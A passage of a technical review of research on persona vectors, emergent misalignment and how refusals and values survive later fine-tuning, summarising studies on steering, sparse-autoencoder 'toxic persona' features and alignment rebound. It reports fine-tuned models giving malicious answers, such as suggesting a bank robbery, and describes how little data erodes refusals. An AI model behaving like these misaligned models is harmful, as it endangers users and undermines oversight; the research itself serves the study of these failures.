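where h is the internal state, ‖v‖ is the length of the persona vector, μ is the average length of the model's states at that layer, and c sets the strength. Suppose the residual stream held only three numbers, which averaged (2, 5, 1) over malicious answers and (2, 1, 4) over harmless ones. The persona vector is then (0, 4, −3), with a length of 5. If a typical state has a length of 10, steering with c = 0.2 adds (0, 1.6, −1.2) to each state. A negative c pushes the model away from malice.

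The vector includes every average difference between the two sets of answers, even differences unrelated to the trait. If the malicious answers are also ruder, part of the vector will represent rudeness. Steering with the whole vector shows whether it has the expected effect, but not which part causes that effect.

### One character out of many

The persona selection model would explain why such directions exist. Marks and colleagues argue that predicting text by or about people requires modeling what they want and how they talk. In their view, a language model therefore learns many characters in pretraining, and post-training refines one of them, the Assistant.

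This implies that training a model to answer question x with y should make the Assistant more like a character who would give that answer. Training on a description of a character's behavior may also be enough to make the model behave that way when playing the character. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model on statements that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to answer as Pangolin, the model wrote in German, although its training had included no examples of Pangolin doing so.

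If the account is right, persona fine-tuning should mostly change which existing representations are active when the model writes as the Assistant, and create few new ones. The account does not cover which weights have to change for this to happen.

The evidence that post-training reuses representations from pretraining may be somewhat biased. Marks and colleagues point out that these inherited representations may be easier to interpret than ones post-training builds from scratch, in which case researchers would mostly find the inherited ones. They are also unsure how much of an AI system's behaviour the Assistant's character explains, and leave open whether a model could pursue goals that belong to no character.

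### Traits early in pretraining

Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested when the directions appear during pretraining, using 17 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B. They studied four traits: evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous. Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so the team described a character named Alex, for example as someone who intends to cause harm, and had the model continue a text about what Alex would do after finding a neighbour's wallet.

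Usable persona vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. The method only works on models that can already write coherent text, so the vectors may exist even earlier. The evil vector's effect levelled off after about 12 billion tokens, while the humour vector barely worked even at the end of pretraining.

Vectors from these early checkpoints also steered the finished assistant, after SFT, DPO and RLVR, which is good evidence that post-training doesn't build such traits from nothing. But the vectors' direction changed a lot during pretraining. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones. That is far above chance in a space with thousands of dimensions, but it leaves most of each final vector not explained by the earliest one.

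Evil vectors computed from one kind of writing, such as dialogues or short stories, also worked on other kinds. The vector from stories raised the evil score in dialogues by 25.5 points out of 100, more than the 18.8 points from the dialogues' own vector.

The team measured how far steering could raise each trait after each stage of post-training. SFT made only impoliteness harder to bring out, presumably because its example answers are polite. Steering towards evil and sycophancy became less effective mainly during DPO, with only a slight further drop during RLVR. These results measure how strongly the model responds to an added vector, not how often it is evil or sycophantic without steering. They suggest that DPO weakened the link between the direction and the model's answers without removing the direction.

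The results for a second model, Apertus 8B, were similar, except that evil vectors from before 13 trillion tokens of pretraining had almost no effect on the finished assistant. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pretraining sets the persona and post-training only adjusts how strongly the model expresses it, which seems too strong for that case. They also studied single traits, so their conclusion may not hold for a full character with many traits and opinions.

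### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning on one narrow fault can change a model's character much more widely. Jan Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that GPT-4o, after training on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect called emergent misalignment.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same effect after training on bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law and mathematics. After training on wrong advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. A version of GPT-4o without safety training became misaligned too, so the effect isn't just a loss of refusals.

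Reinforcement learning that rewarded bad advice also made models misaligned. Rewards carry little information, so Wang and colleagues suggest that a misaligned character is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents one. Before answering, some of their reasoning models wrote descriptions of the character they had taken on, such as a "bad boy persona".

The team looked for this character inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. They selected the 1,000 features whose average activity on 44 test prompts had risen most after fine-tuning, then steered the model with each one and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment.

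The most powerful feature, called the "toxic persona" feature, ranked only tenth by increase. In pretraining text, it responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Steering the original GPT-4o towards it caused misaligned answers, and steering the fine-tuned models away from it suppressed such answers.

The misalignment was also easy to reverse. After training on insecure code, a further 200 benign examples fully suppressed it, and benign data could work even when it was unrelated to the original fault. Because a few hundred examples can bring out or suppress the character, training seems more likely to select an existing character than to slowly build a new one. The suppression doesn't show that the model has returned to its original internal state, since a different state could produce the same answers.

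Marks and colleagues count emergent misalignment as evidence for the persona selection model, but a reader objected that the theory could have explained the opposite result equally well. Most people who write insecure code are careless rather than malicious, so a model that stayed friendly after training on insecure code would also have seemed to fit. A team member replied that the training examples have flaws inserted for no apparent reason, which looks more like malice than carelessness. The team member also cited another experiment, in which a model trained to use outdated bird names answered as if it were the nineteenth century and said that the United States had 38 states.

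The objection to Marks and colleagues still has some force. The bird-name result is hard to reinterpret, as the critic partly conceded, but neither side wrote down a prediction beforehand. The theory also gives no estimate of how many answers should turn malicious. If one in a hundred programmers who write insecure code is malicious, a model that mimicked the whole group would be malicious about 1% of the time. It is unclear whether the theory predicts that rate or a much higher one.

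### Most of the changed features are not about alignment

The toxic persona feature might suggest that fine-tuning on bad advice mostly changes a few features related to bad characters, but the changes were less confined than that in the four open models studied by Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They trained one copy of each model on subtly harmful advice and another on good advice from the same field, so that comparing the two would cancel out changes due only to the subject. The copies trained on harmful advice gave misaligned answers to 17% to 35% of unrelated questions, compared with at most 0.42% for those trained on good advice.

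The team then examined the 200 features that had risen most and the 200 that had fallen most in each field. Most had no apparent connection to alignment and responded to things like conversation structure, prompt layout or particular tokens. Among the rest, features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play had risen, and features for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity had fallen.

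The team picked about 30 features per model that looked relevant from these lists and steered the model with each one. The table shows how many of these features could cause misalignment and compares the strongest feature's effect with the worst result from fine-tuning.

| Model | Features tested | Features that caused misalignment | Misaligned answers, strongest feature | Misaligned answers, fine-tuning |
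|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62.1% | 35.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 35.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 24.6% | 22.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 16.3% | 24.6% |

How much a feature had changed did not predict how well it worked for steering. Random features from the same lists almost never caused misalignment, so the researchers' interpretations of the features were a better guide than the size of the change. But those interpretations are subjective, and the researchers may have missed features whose role wasn't obvious.

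The features that best caused misalignment were not always the best at removing it. In Qwen and Gemma 2, steering away from the strongest feature failed to correct the fine-tuned models across all three fields. Strengthening a feature that fine-tuning had weakened could work very well. In Llama, strengthening a feature for claims about being an assistant cut misaligned answers after medical training from 22.9% to 1.7%. Fine-tuning therefore seems to weaken the model's usual character as well as strengthen a bad one.

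Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents for text that activated the harmful features. They found villains from fiction, accounts of domination and a lot of cynical opinion writing. Fine-tuning on these documents did not produce coherent misalignment, even after the team turned them into answers to questions. When GPT-4o-mini wrote new questions and answers based on the same documents, a model fine-tuned on them gave misaligned answers up to 10.4% of the time. With questions and answers based on random documents, the rate was 4.0% for the same model and setting, so both the content and the form of the training data mattered.

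One interpretation in the paper is that fine-tuning attaches a character from pretraining to the role of assistant. On this view, training on a story about a villain has little effect on the assistant's character, because the model already learned about villains in pretraining, but training on a villain's answers in the assistant's own voice attaches that character to the assistant. The experiment doesn't establish this, because the human-written documents also differed from the new ones in style and often made the models incoherent.

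### Steering and training can use different directions

A successful steering experiment shows that adding a direction to a model is enough to produce a behaviour. Fine-tuning may produce the same behaviour without moving the model along that direction, because the later layers can turn many different states into similar words. A stricter test of whether fine-tuning uses the direction is to remove it from the fine-tuned model and see whether the behaviour disappears.

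*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* did both in Qwen2.5-32B. The study first used Chen's method to build a persona vector in the ordinary instruction-tuned model. The vector worked well for steering, since adding it produced misaligned answers up to 11.5% of the time.

The next test used a copy of the model that had become misaligned after fine-tuning on bad medical advice. About 21% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. Removing a direction computed from those misaligned answers cut the rate to about 10%, while removing a random direction made no real difference. Removing the vector that had worked for steering did not help either (27.3%). The copy's misalignment evidently depended on something captured by the direction from its own answers, but not on the direction that had caused misalignment in the original model.

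This comparison is imperfect because removing the steering vector had its largest effect at the last layer, where the vector acts directly on the output, and removing it from all layers made the model incoherent. A better-matched test might still show that the model uses the vector a little.

*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* also reports that adding a misalignment direction while training all the weights on insecure code left the rate of misaligned answers at 0.50%, the same as without steering. Chen and colleagues add persona vectors during training to prevent a model from acquiring a trait, since the weights don't have to learn a change that the researchers already supply. On that reasoning, the result is roughly what one would expect whether or not training normally uses the direction.

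The study's opposite intervention, pushing the model away from its misalignment direction during training on bad medical advice, is more informative. It raised the rate of misaligned answers from 19.2% to 28.4%, and from 24.2% to 49.7% in the 7B model. Random directions did not have this effect. Training seems to have compensated by moving the model further towards misalignment, so in this case it probably does use the direction or something close to it. Showing this requires experiments on training, because a direction that successfully steers a finished model may not be one that training uses.

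### Transfer between subjects, layer by layer

If steering can't show where fine-tuning acts, another approach is to train only some of the layers and measure how far a trait spreads. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) used SFT to train five instruction-tuned models either to give unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports, or to flatter users who asked about law or medicine. (This is not the Mukherjee who studied sparse weight updates.) The team then measured how often each model showed the same trait in other subjects, such as cooking, DIY or finance.

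When they trained all the layers, the rates in the two subjects followed a simple relationship:

Φ⁻¹(p_out) ≈ α + β · Φ⁻¹(p_in).

Here p_in is the share of answers that show the trait in the subject used for training, and p_out is the share in another subject. The probit function, Φ⁻¹, converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. It turns 16% into about −1, 50% into 0 and 84% into about 1. The intercept α and the slope β depend on the pair of subjects. A steeper slope means the trait spreads more to the other subject for the same increase, on this scale, in the training subject.

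For unsafe advice about medicine and DIY, this line fitted the results from all five models closely (R² = 0.97, where 1 would be a perfect fit). Changing the learning rate, the length of training or the weight decay mostly moved a model along the line, so these changes reduced unsafe DIY advice mainly by making the model learn less of the unsafe medical advice. The line is less reliable for models not yet measured. When the researchers predicted each model from the other four, the median R² was 0.67 for unsafe advice and 0.94 for sycophancy.

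Training only three neighbouring layers did change the slope. The slope from medical to DIY advice was 0.63 when the team trained the bottom three layers, nearest the input, and 0.37 when they trained the top three. Suppose two models each give unsafe medical advice 50% of the time and unsafe DIY advice 16% of the time. Further training raises the medical figure to 84% in both, which is one step on the probit scale. The DIY figure then rises to about 36% with a slope of 0.63, and to about 26% with a slope of 0.37.

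Both models in the example start at the same point, but real lines can have different intercepts, so a shallower slope doesn't guarantee less transfer at every stage. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues report less transfer from the top layers once a model has learned the trait well.

Training only the top layers gave a shallower slope for unsafe advice than training only the bottom layers in all ten pairs of subjects, and in 48 of 50 comparisons within a single model. Training the bottom layers sometimes spread the trait more than training the whole network. In OLMo 3 7B, the slope from medicine to extreme sports was 1.15 for the bottom three layers, 0.82 for all layers and 0.69 for the top three. In Qwen2.5 7B, however, the slope from medicine to cybersecurity was about 0.77 for both the bottom three layers and the whole network.

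The depth of the trained layers had no such effect on sycophancy. Models flattered users about as often in new subjects as in the one they had trained on, whether the team trained the bottom or the top layers. The researchers suggest that sycophancy generalises more easily.

A possible reason is that flattery uses much the same words in every subject. The top layers could learn a phrase such as "excellent question" and use it for contracts and mortgages alike. Unsafe advice needs different content in each subject, since knowing the wrong dose of a drug doesn't help with giving bad advice about wiring a socket. A general tendency to give bad advice may therefore need a change early enough for later layers to work out the details. Nobody has tested this explanation, but if it is right, the effect of depth depends on what the character has to do, not on the fact that it is a character.

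Steering follows a different pattern. In Qwen2.5 14B, steering at the middle layers produced the most unsafe advice, and the slope neither rose nor fell consistently with depth. The effect of steering at a layer is therefore a poor guide to how training at that layer will generalise.

The test topics in this study were all fairly similar to the training topics, because every question asked for advice. A model that had learned to give bad advice of any kind would score highly even if it weren't malicious in other ways. The questions used to test for emergent misalignment, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, differ more from the training data.

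### LoRA and full fine-tuning

Using LoRA instead of training all the weights made little difference in the study of transfer. In Qwen2.5-14B, the slopes for the two methods differed by at most 0.13 in any of the five other subjects. But in Qwen2.5-32B, whether training on insecure code produced a bad persona at all depended on the method. The table shows how often the instruction-tuned model gave misaligned answers to eight questions unrelated to the training data.

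| Training data for Qwen2.5-32B | LoRA | All weights |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 3.4% | 0.3% |
| Bad medical advice | 25.1% | 22.1% |
| Good medical advice | 0.3% | 1.0% |

The figures for insecure code combine four training runs, while each medical figure comes from a single run. In a fifth run on insecure code, LoRA again produced misalignment and full fine-tuning did not. In total, LoRA produced misalignment in four of the five insecure-code runs.

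The two studies agree more than they seem to. Bad medical advice also spread under both methods in the 32B model, and the study of transfer trained models only on advice and sycophancy, not on insecure code. The studies also measured different things. A slope shows how much a trait spreads as a model learns it, so two methods with the same slope can still give very different rates if the model learns the trait more under one of them. Model size may matter too. The study of transfer used models with up to 14 billion weights, and when the other study trained 7B and 14B models on insecure code with LoRA, misalignment stayed at or below about 2%.

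*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* proposes an explanation for the result with code. Writing insecure code is very different from giving malicious answers in conversation, and fine-tuning all the weights can teach the coding habit separately. A low-rank update is more constrained, so strengthening an existing malicious character that also writes insecure code may be easier. Bad medical advice is closer to that character, so both methods bring it out.

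Some evidence supports this. When the rank of the LoRA update rose from 1 to 64, misaligned answers fell from 10.4% to 1.3%. But the higher-rank updates also fitted the training data better, so the extent of training could explain part of the drop. In another test, pushing the model towards the misalignment direction made insecure code easier to predict, as the explanation requires. But it also made secure code easier to predict, by about 70% as much, so most of the benefit apparently had little to do with security.

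The share of the LoRA update along the misalignment direction was also 3.7 times that expected by chance, compared with 1.4 times for full fine-tuning. However, the study had computed that direction from the answers of LoRA-trained models, and the concentration did not appear along the independently built persona vector. The evidence that the two methods led to different behaviour is therefore stronger than the evidence that the proposed mechanism explains the difference.

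A simple version of the persona selection model does not easily explain this contrast. The insecure code gave the same evidence about the Assistant's character in both cases, but only one method made the Assistant noticeably malicious. The theory could accommodate this if evidence from training affects the character only when the model has no easier way to fit the data. It would then have to explain the effect of the training method as well as the text.

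### After an out-of-character first turn

These experiments mostly concern characters that developers didn't intend to create. Maiya and colleagues deliberately trained eleven characters with a method called Open Character Training. They first tested whether the characters were more than role-play by telling the models to drop any act and answer as their real selves. Characters that came only from a system prompt often disappeared. Those produced by steering persisted well in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B but poorly in Qwen2.5 7B. Fine-tuned characters were the most robust on average.

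A further test began the conversation out of character. The original model, before any character training, answered a user's first question. The user then said "Tell me more", and the character-trained model wrote the second answer. A classifier tried to identify which of the eleven characters the second answer came from. The table shows the classifier's F1 score, which combines the share of each character's answers it found with the share of its guesses for that character that were right. A perfect score is 1.

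| Model | After DPO only | After DPO and SFT on the model's own transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 | 0.95 |

After DPO alone, the character was still recognisable in most cases, but models more often slipped back into the manner of the first answer. The second stage made them much more consistent. Maiya and colleagues credit the introspective content of the transcripts. A simpler explanation is that the second stage may have helped partly by giving the model practice at staying in character over several turns, since 2,000 of the 12,000 transcripts are ten-turn conversations. Training for the same length of time on multi-turn conversations written in character but without self-reflection would separate the two explanations.

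The classifier may also respond mainly to style. It would probably still label a model sarcastic if the model kept its jokes but lost its judgment about what to mock. Every model in this test was trained into its character with LoRA, so the result doesn't show whether training all the weights would work as well.

Still, this setting would be a good one for making the token-level measurements that are missing for personas. After an ordinary first answer, the original model would most likely continue in the same way, so a trained model that returns to its character has to depart from the original's predictions mid-conversation.

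## Which behaviours survive further fine-tuning

A model that returns to its usual character after an odd first turn in a conversation may still lose that character in another round of training. Companies fine-tune released models on their own data, and developers keep adding stages of post-training, so a useful behaviour has to last through unrelated training.

### Measuring durability

A behaviour is durable if a model loses little of it per unit of later training. If a score falls from s₀ to s₁ over n training examples, the rate of loss is

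(s₀ − s₁) / n.

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, use the numerator of this fraction to measure changes in refusal. Their "refusal erosion" is the share of harmful requests a model refuses before a training stage minus the share it refuses afterwards. They give every model the same later training, so they don't need to divide by its length. They measure the change rather than the final level because one model can refuse more than another after a stage only because it refused more at the start.

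Comparing the durability of two different behaviours is much harder, because the result can depend on whether we measure the fall in successes or the rise in failures. Suppose fine-tuning lowers a model's refusals of harmful requests from 95% to 88% and its accuracy on questions in Swahili from 60% to 48%. Refusals have fallen by 7% of their starting level and accuracy by 20%, so refusal looks more durable. But harmful answers have risen from 5% to 12%, an increase of 140%, while wrong answers in Swahili have risen by 30%, which makes refusal look far less durable.

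The type of later training also matters, not just the amount, as the 138 models that Cao and colleagues fine-tuned on harmless data showed.

### The theory of elasticity

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) propose elasticity as a general reason why post-training might be fragile. A model is elastic if, after alignment, a simple procedure and a dataset much smaller than the one used to align it can bring it back close to its original behaviour.

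Ji and colleagues treat a language model as a compression program, since a model that predicts a text well can encode it in few bits. The model has limited capacity for all its training data, so it achieves the best overall fit by favouring the largest dataset. According to their theorem, if the pretraining data are k times as large as the alignment data, adding a small third dataset worsens the model's fit to the alignment data about k times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data. With k = 1,000, if the fit to the pretraining data worsens by 0.001 units, the fit to the alignment data worsens by roughly one unit. They compare this to a stiff spring and a soft spring joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the soft one much further.

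The theory predicts that models resist moving away from pretraining ("resistance"), and that the further alignment has moved them, the faster they return ("rebound").

To test resistance, the team fine-tuned three Llama base models in three steps, saved a copy after each step, and had the copies answer new prompts. They then trained later copies on earlier copies' answers, and earlier copies on later copies' answers. Training later copies on earlier answers gave the lower training loss in all 27 comparisons. Some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The two losses also come from different texts, so the earlier copies' answers may simply have been easier to predict.

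One test of rebound, a model's tendency to return to its pretrained behaviour, trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models with more safe training started out safer but deteriorated faster at first, before the decline levelled off. Larger models and models with more pretraining also deteriorated faster at first. These results fit the theory, but unsafe examples also teach a model to give unsafe answers, so the experiment can't distinguish a model that is returning to its pretrained behaviour from one that is learning from the new data.

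The theorem also describes a model trained on all three datasets together, where only their sizes matter. In practice, the fine-tuning data come last, and the order may matter a great deal.

*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends the theory to single training examples. It argues that the examples most likely to make a model revert to its pretrained behaviour are those where the aligned model's predictions differ most from the training targets.

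### Rebound in both directions

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derive a rebound that gives pretraining no special role. Let a be the probability that the model gives an aligned answer. At a given token, let p⁺ be its next-token probabilities when the answer will turn out aligned, and p⁻ those when it won't. In the simplest version of their formula, the rebound force during SFT is

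−a Σ(pᵢ⁺)² + (1 − a) Σ(pᵢ⁻)².

A negative value pushes the model away from alignment. The training data exert a separate "driving force", which depends on whether their next tokens look more like p⁺ or p⁻.

Each sum is 1 if the answers always begin with the same token and 0.1 if they are spread evenly over ten tokens. Suppose a model refuses harmful requests 90% of the time, always with the same first word, while its harmful answers begin with any of ten equally likely words. The rebound force is −0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.89. If the refusals also began with ten equally likely words, it would be −0.08. Refusals that always begin the same way should therefore be easier to undo than varied ones, which is a problem for chat models that open nearly all their refusals with the same few phrases.

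The force can also push a model back towards alignment, because the second term dominates when the model nearly always gives the same kind of misaligned answer. This would help explain why a couple of hundred benign examples could reverse emergent misalignment.

Huang and colleagues also found that models that had lost their alignment regained it faster than they had first learned it. The effect appeared for safety, emergent misalignment and the sentiment of generated text. It implies that later training had not fully returned the models to their pretrained state. The derivation assumes that training examples influence one another in a fairly constant way, which previous work supports only for limited runs that train all the weights of base models.

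### Harmless training without a rebound

Ji and colleagues tested rebound by training on data that opposed the behaviour. Most users who fine-tune a model aren't trying to reverse the behaviour, and the evidence for rebound under ordinary training is weaker.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, varying only the text about AI in the data. One version was trained with extra synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems face a high-stakes choice and act well. Another was trained with documents in which they act badly. A third was trained on data filtered to remove most text about AI, and a fourth on the ordinary data.

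Each test question offered two actions. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' stated goals or to the AI's own. Before post-training, the model trained on ordinary data chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, and the model trained with good examples chose it 9% of the time. After identical SFT and DPO, and with a prompt asking the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rates were 34% and 9%.

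The team then trained all four models on another 728 million tokens of Python exercises and multiple-choice questions. The rates stayed close to where post-training had left them. If the models were elastic in this setting, their answers should have drifted back towards those of the base models.

This is good evidence that models don't automatically return to their pretrained behaviour, but the training was less likely than usual to change the test results. It included multiple-choice questions that the models had already seen, so it continued to train them on the kind of answer the test required. The models also only had to choose between two actions in the test, which is quite different from writing a refusal to a harmful request.

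All four models became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous recommendations for extreme sports. The good examples in the pretraining data did not protect against this, and no version of the data did consistently better than the others.

### Values from the start of pretraining

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) tested whether a character lasts better if a model learns it from the beginning. They wrote a constitution, a list of principles for the character, and had another model add short first-person reflections based on it to web documents. Each reflection followed a special token marking the assistant's voice. About 10% of the documents received a reflection, and by length, half of these documents were harmful and half harmless. The reflections averaged 53 tokens and made up 0.55% of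 the training text.

The team then trained models with three billion weights on 500 billion tokens each. One had reflections in its training data from the start, one had them only in the last stage of pretraining ("midtraining"), and one had them at both points. Two other models had no reflections, and one of these also learned nothing from the harmful documents. The early and late versions learned from the same text and differed only in timing.

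All the models then went through SFT on the same 300,000 conversations, 10% of them about safety, with answers written in the character's voice. This stage had to connect the assistant to the character from pretraining. With the original answers to the same prompts, most of the benefit on moral dilemmas disappeared.

The models that had reflections from the start followed the constitution best. They also chose better in dilemmas unlike anything in their training, such as whether an AI should report faked results in a trial of a life-saving drug or hide them so that patients can keep taking it. On these dilemmas, models with early reflections beat those with late ones by about 19 percentage points. The gap was only about 4 points in smaller models trained on a fifth of the pretraining data. However, late reflections worked at least as well as early ones for resisting harmful requests.

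The model with early reflections retained some of what it had learned after SFT, even when the SFT data didn't cover it. The team removed every SFT example that cited particular articles of the constitution, then asked questions that called for those articles. The model with early reflections still cited them at 21% of its usual rate, while the model without reflections never cited them.

The harder test was further training on 60,000 samples of chemistry teaching material. Compliance with plainly worded harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, depending on the model, and including reflections early in training did not clearly prevent this. The models' values weakened too, but the models trained with reflections from the start still scored highest on both tests of values.

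The team repeated the chemistry training but mixed in 3,000 safety examples from the earlier SFT data, equal to 5% of the number of chemistry samples. This reuse of old training data, called replay, brought harmful compliance back to about 2% in every model and reversed most of the loss in values.

### Are values deeper than refusals?

Minder and colleagues suggest that values "sit deeper than refusals", partly because two interventions on the finished models damaged refusals much more than values. One changed the marker that introduces the assistant's answer, and the other interfered directly with the model's internal mechanism for refusing. The second intervention targeted refusals, so the damage it did to them is expected and is weak evidence of how deeply either behaviour sits. An equally direct intervention on the values would make a fairer comparison.

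The change of marker is better evidence because it wasn't designed to affect refusal in particular. Values barely changed, while refusals broke down in every model. But refusal may depend more on the marker, as earlier findings about template tokens suggest, so this difference doesn't necessarily mean that values are more durable under training.

The two behaviours also came from different stages. The early models were exposed to the character's values throughout pretraining but learned to refuse users mainly in SFT. The experiment may therefore show that whatever a model learns early lasts longer than what it learns late. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to teach one model refusals early and values late, and another the reverse.

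The scoring also makes values look more durable than refusals, because a modest change in the model can leave the values score unchanged and still shift the main jailbreak score a lot. For each question about values, the team compared the probabilities the model gave to the printed options. If the probability of the better option falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the model still counts as choosing it. For refusals, the models wrote their own answers, and the jailbreak score counted an attack as successful if any of five attempts produced a harmful answer. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of being harmful, at least one of the five will be harmful 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵).

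The chemistry training made the models unable to answer with a single letter, so the team supplied the words "The best course of action is option" and compared the probabilities of what came next. This is a reasonable fix, but the new way of asking could account for part of the measured change in values.

A model can also keep its lead on a test of values without losing those values more slowly. If one model falls from 80% to 65% and another from 60% to 45%, the first still leads, but both have lost 15 points. The result shows that early training left the models with better values after the chemistry course. It doesn't establish that those values are more durable than refusals or than the same values learned late.

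The chemistry result also limits what one can conclude from Tice and colleagues' finding that harmless training hardly changed their models' choices. The chemistry texts were harmless too, but they took the models away from their usual way of answering, whereas the models partly practised it in Tice and colleagues' training.

### Capabilities can suffer more than refusals

In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) tracked a wider set of behaviours. They fine-tuned seven chat models with 4 to 80 billion weights on legal and medical data, using SFT, DPO or both, and tested them on 28 existing benchmarks. They report most results as percentage changes from the original model's score.

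The largest losses were often in abilities unrelated to safety. After SFT on legal data, the Llama models' performance in other languages fell by 29.4%. Refusal of unsafe requests fell by between 1.1% for Qwen and 7.1% for Llama. A company that tested its legal model only in English, and only for refusals, could miss the larger loss in other languages.

But the multilingual figure comes from SFT and the refusal figures come from DPO. After DPO, performance in other languages fell by around 9%, much closer to the 7.1% for refusal. As in the Swahili example, percentage changes also make a loss of refusals look small when a model starts out refusing nearly everything harmful. The results show that refusal isn't uniquely fragile, but they don't show that it is more durable than multilingual skill.

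The method of later training made a large difference. When Thede and colleagues matched the training conditions, the average loss was 12.7% after SFT and 2.7% after DPO. DPO after SFT could also reverse some of the loss. In the Llama models, it cut the loss in instruction following from 13.5% to 1.7%.

Default habits changed even more than skills. After SFT, the Gemma models' answers scored 39.3% lower for length and detail, and their use of formatting such as bullet points and tables fell by 46.5%. Their tendency to attempt incomplete requests fell by 54.9%, because they refused more often. "Forgetting" is a slightly misleading word for these changes, since the models may have replaced their old habits with the style of the new training data and still be able to write longer answers if asked.

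Average scores can also hide lost knowledge. If a model forgets the name of one president and learns another, its average stays the same. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares answers question by question.

They also corrected for guessing. For questions with k options, and with accuracy A before training and B after, the share of answers that should change from right to wrong through luck alone is

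[(1 − A) / (k − 1)] × (1 − B).

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 four-option questions correctly both before and after training, but 15 answers change from right to wrong and 15 from wrong to right. The formula gives (0.4/3) × 0.4, or about 5 in 100, so luck explains about five of the 15 losses. The model has forgotten the other ten or so.

Across nearly 30 combinations of model and training, Harmon and colleagues mostly found low to moderate forgetting. Instruction tuning caused the most forgetting on questions about culture and general knowledge, but improved mathematics. Reasoning training that started from a base model produced a similar pattern, with larger gains in mathematics and logic. Further reasoning training on models that could already follow instructions changed little with small datasets and had mixed effects with large ones.

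Larger models generally forgot fewer facts under ordinary training, but Ji and colleagues found that larger models lost safe behaviour faster at first when trained on unsafe answers. Both results can hold because they concern different behaviours and different kinds of training. Thede and colleagues found no consistent effect of size.

A model that answers a question wrongly after fine-tuning may still have the knowledge. For example, a model specialised in coding might answer a question about who was president of the United States and then continue with code, which makes the answer hard to extract for scoring. Including example questions in the prompt reduced this problem. Some capabilities therefore seem forgotten, like some refusals seem lost, because the model fails to use what it still contains.

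### Safety across the stages of OLMo 3

*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve released checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B on two sets of harmful requests. The table shows how often another language model judged the final answers unsafe. If each new stage of training wore away safety, this rate should be lowest just after safety training and rise steadily from there.

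| OLMo 3 7B version | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruct, after SFT | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, final | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think, after SFT | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, final | 7.6% | 15.3% |

SFT brought most of the improvement in safety. DPO then raised the unsafe rate in both branches, and reinforcement learning reversed some of that increase on SORRY-Bench.

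The models trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model varied even more. On SORRY-Bench, the unsafe rate was 10.3% after training on instruction following, 35.1% after mathematics and 55.7% after general tasks. The judge counted an answer as unsafe only if it gave substantive help with the harmful request, so the low figure could reflect confused or useless answers rather than learned refusals.

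The Instruct and Think versions were trained with different data and objectives, and Latif and colleagues do not attribute the gap between them to reasoning itself. The gap is still a reason to test a model's safety after every training stage, including stages that aren't supposed to affect it.

### When to introduce safety

Early reflections have an advantage, but the evidence on refusals does not support teaching every safety behaviour as early as possible.

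Lu and colleagues trained copies of an early one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 checkpoint for another 500 million tokens. One copy was trained on ordinary web text and another on safety text, which consisted of harmful scenarios, unsafe drafts and critiques of those drafts. After identical SFT, the two were almost equally good at refusing, following instructions and answering general questions. Ordinary DPO then lowered the refusal rate by 32.2 percentage points in the web copy and 24.0 in the safety copy. Reinforcement learning on greatest common divisors, used instead of DPO, lowered it by 16.9 and 6.1 points respectively, although both copies learned the arithmetic equally well.

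The order of the training text made a large difference to how much DPO reduced refusals. The next table shows the drop in refusal rate, in percentage points, for two copies of the model trained on the same safety text and filtered web text in opposite orders.

| Test of refusal | Safety text last | Safety text first |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 2.6 | 12.7 |
| BeaverTails | 25.2 | 44.2 |
| XSTest, unsafe prompts | 34.8 | 50.7 |

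The datasets were the same size, so a theory based only on dataset size, such as Ji and colleagues' theorem, can't explain this difference. The result also shows that two models can pass the same tests after SFT and still differ in how much they lose during further fine-tuning.

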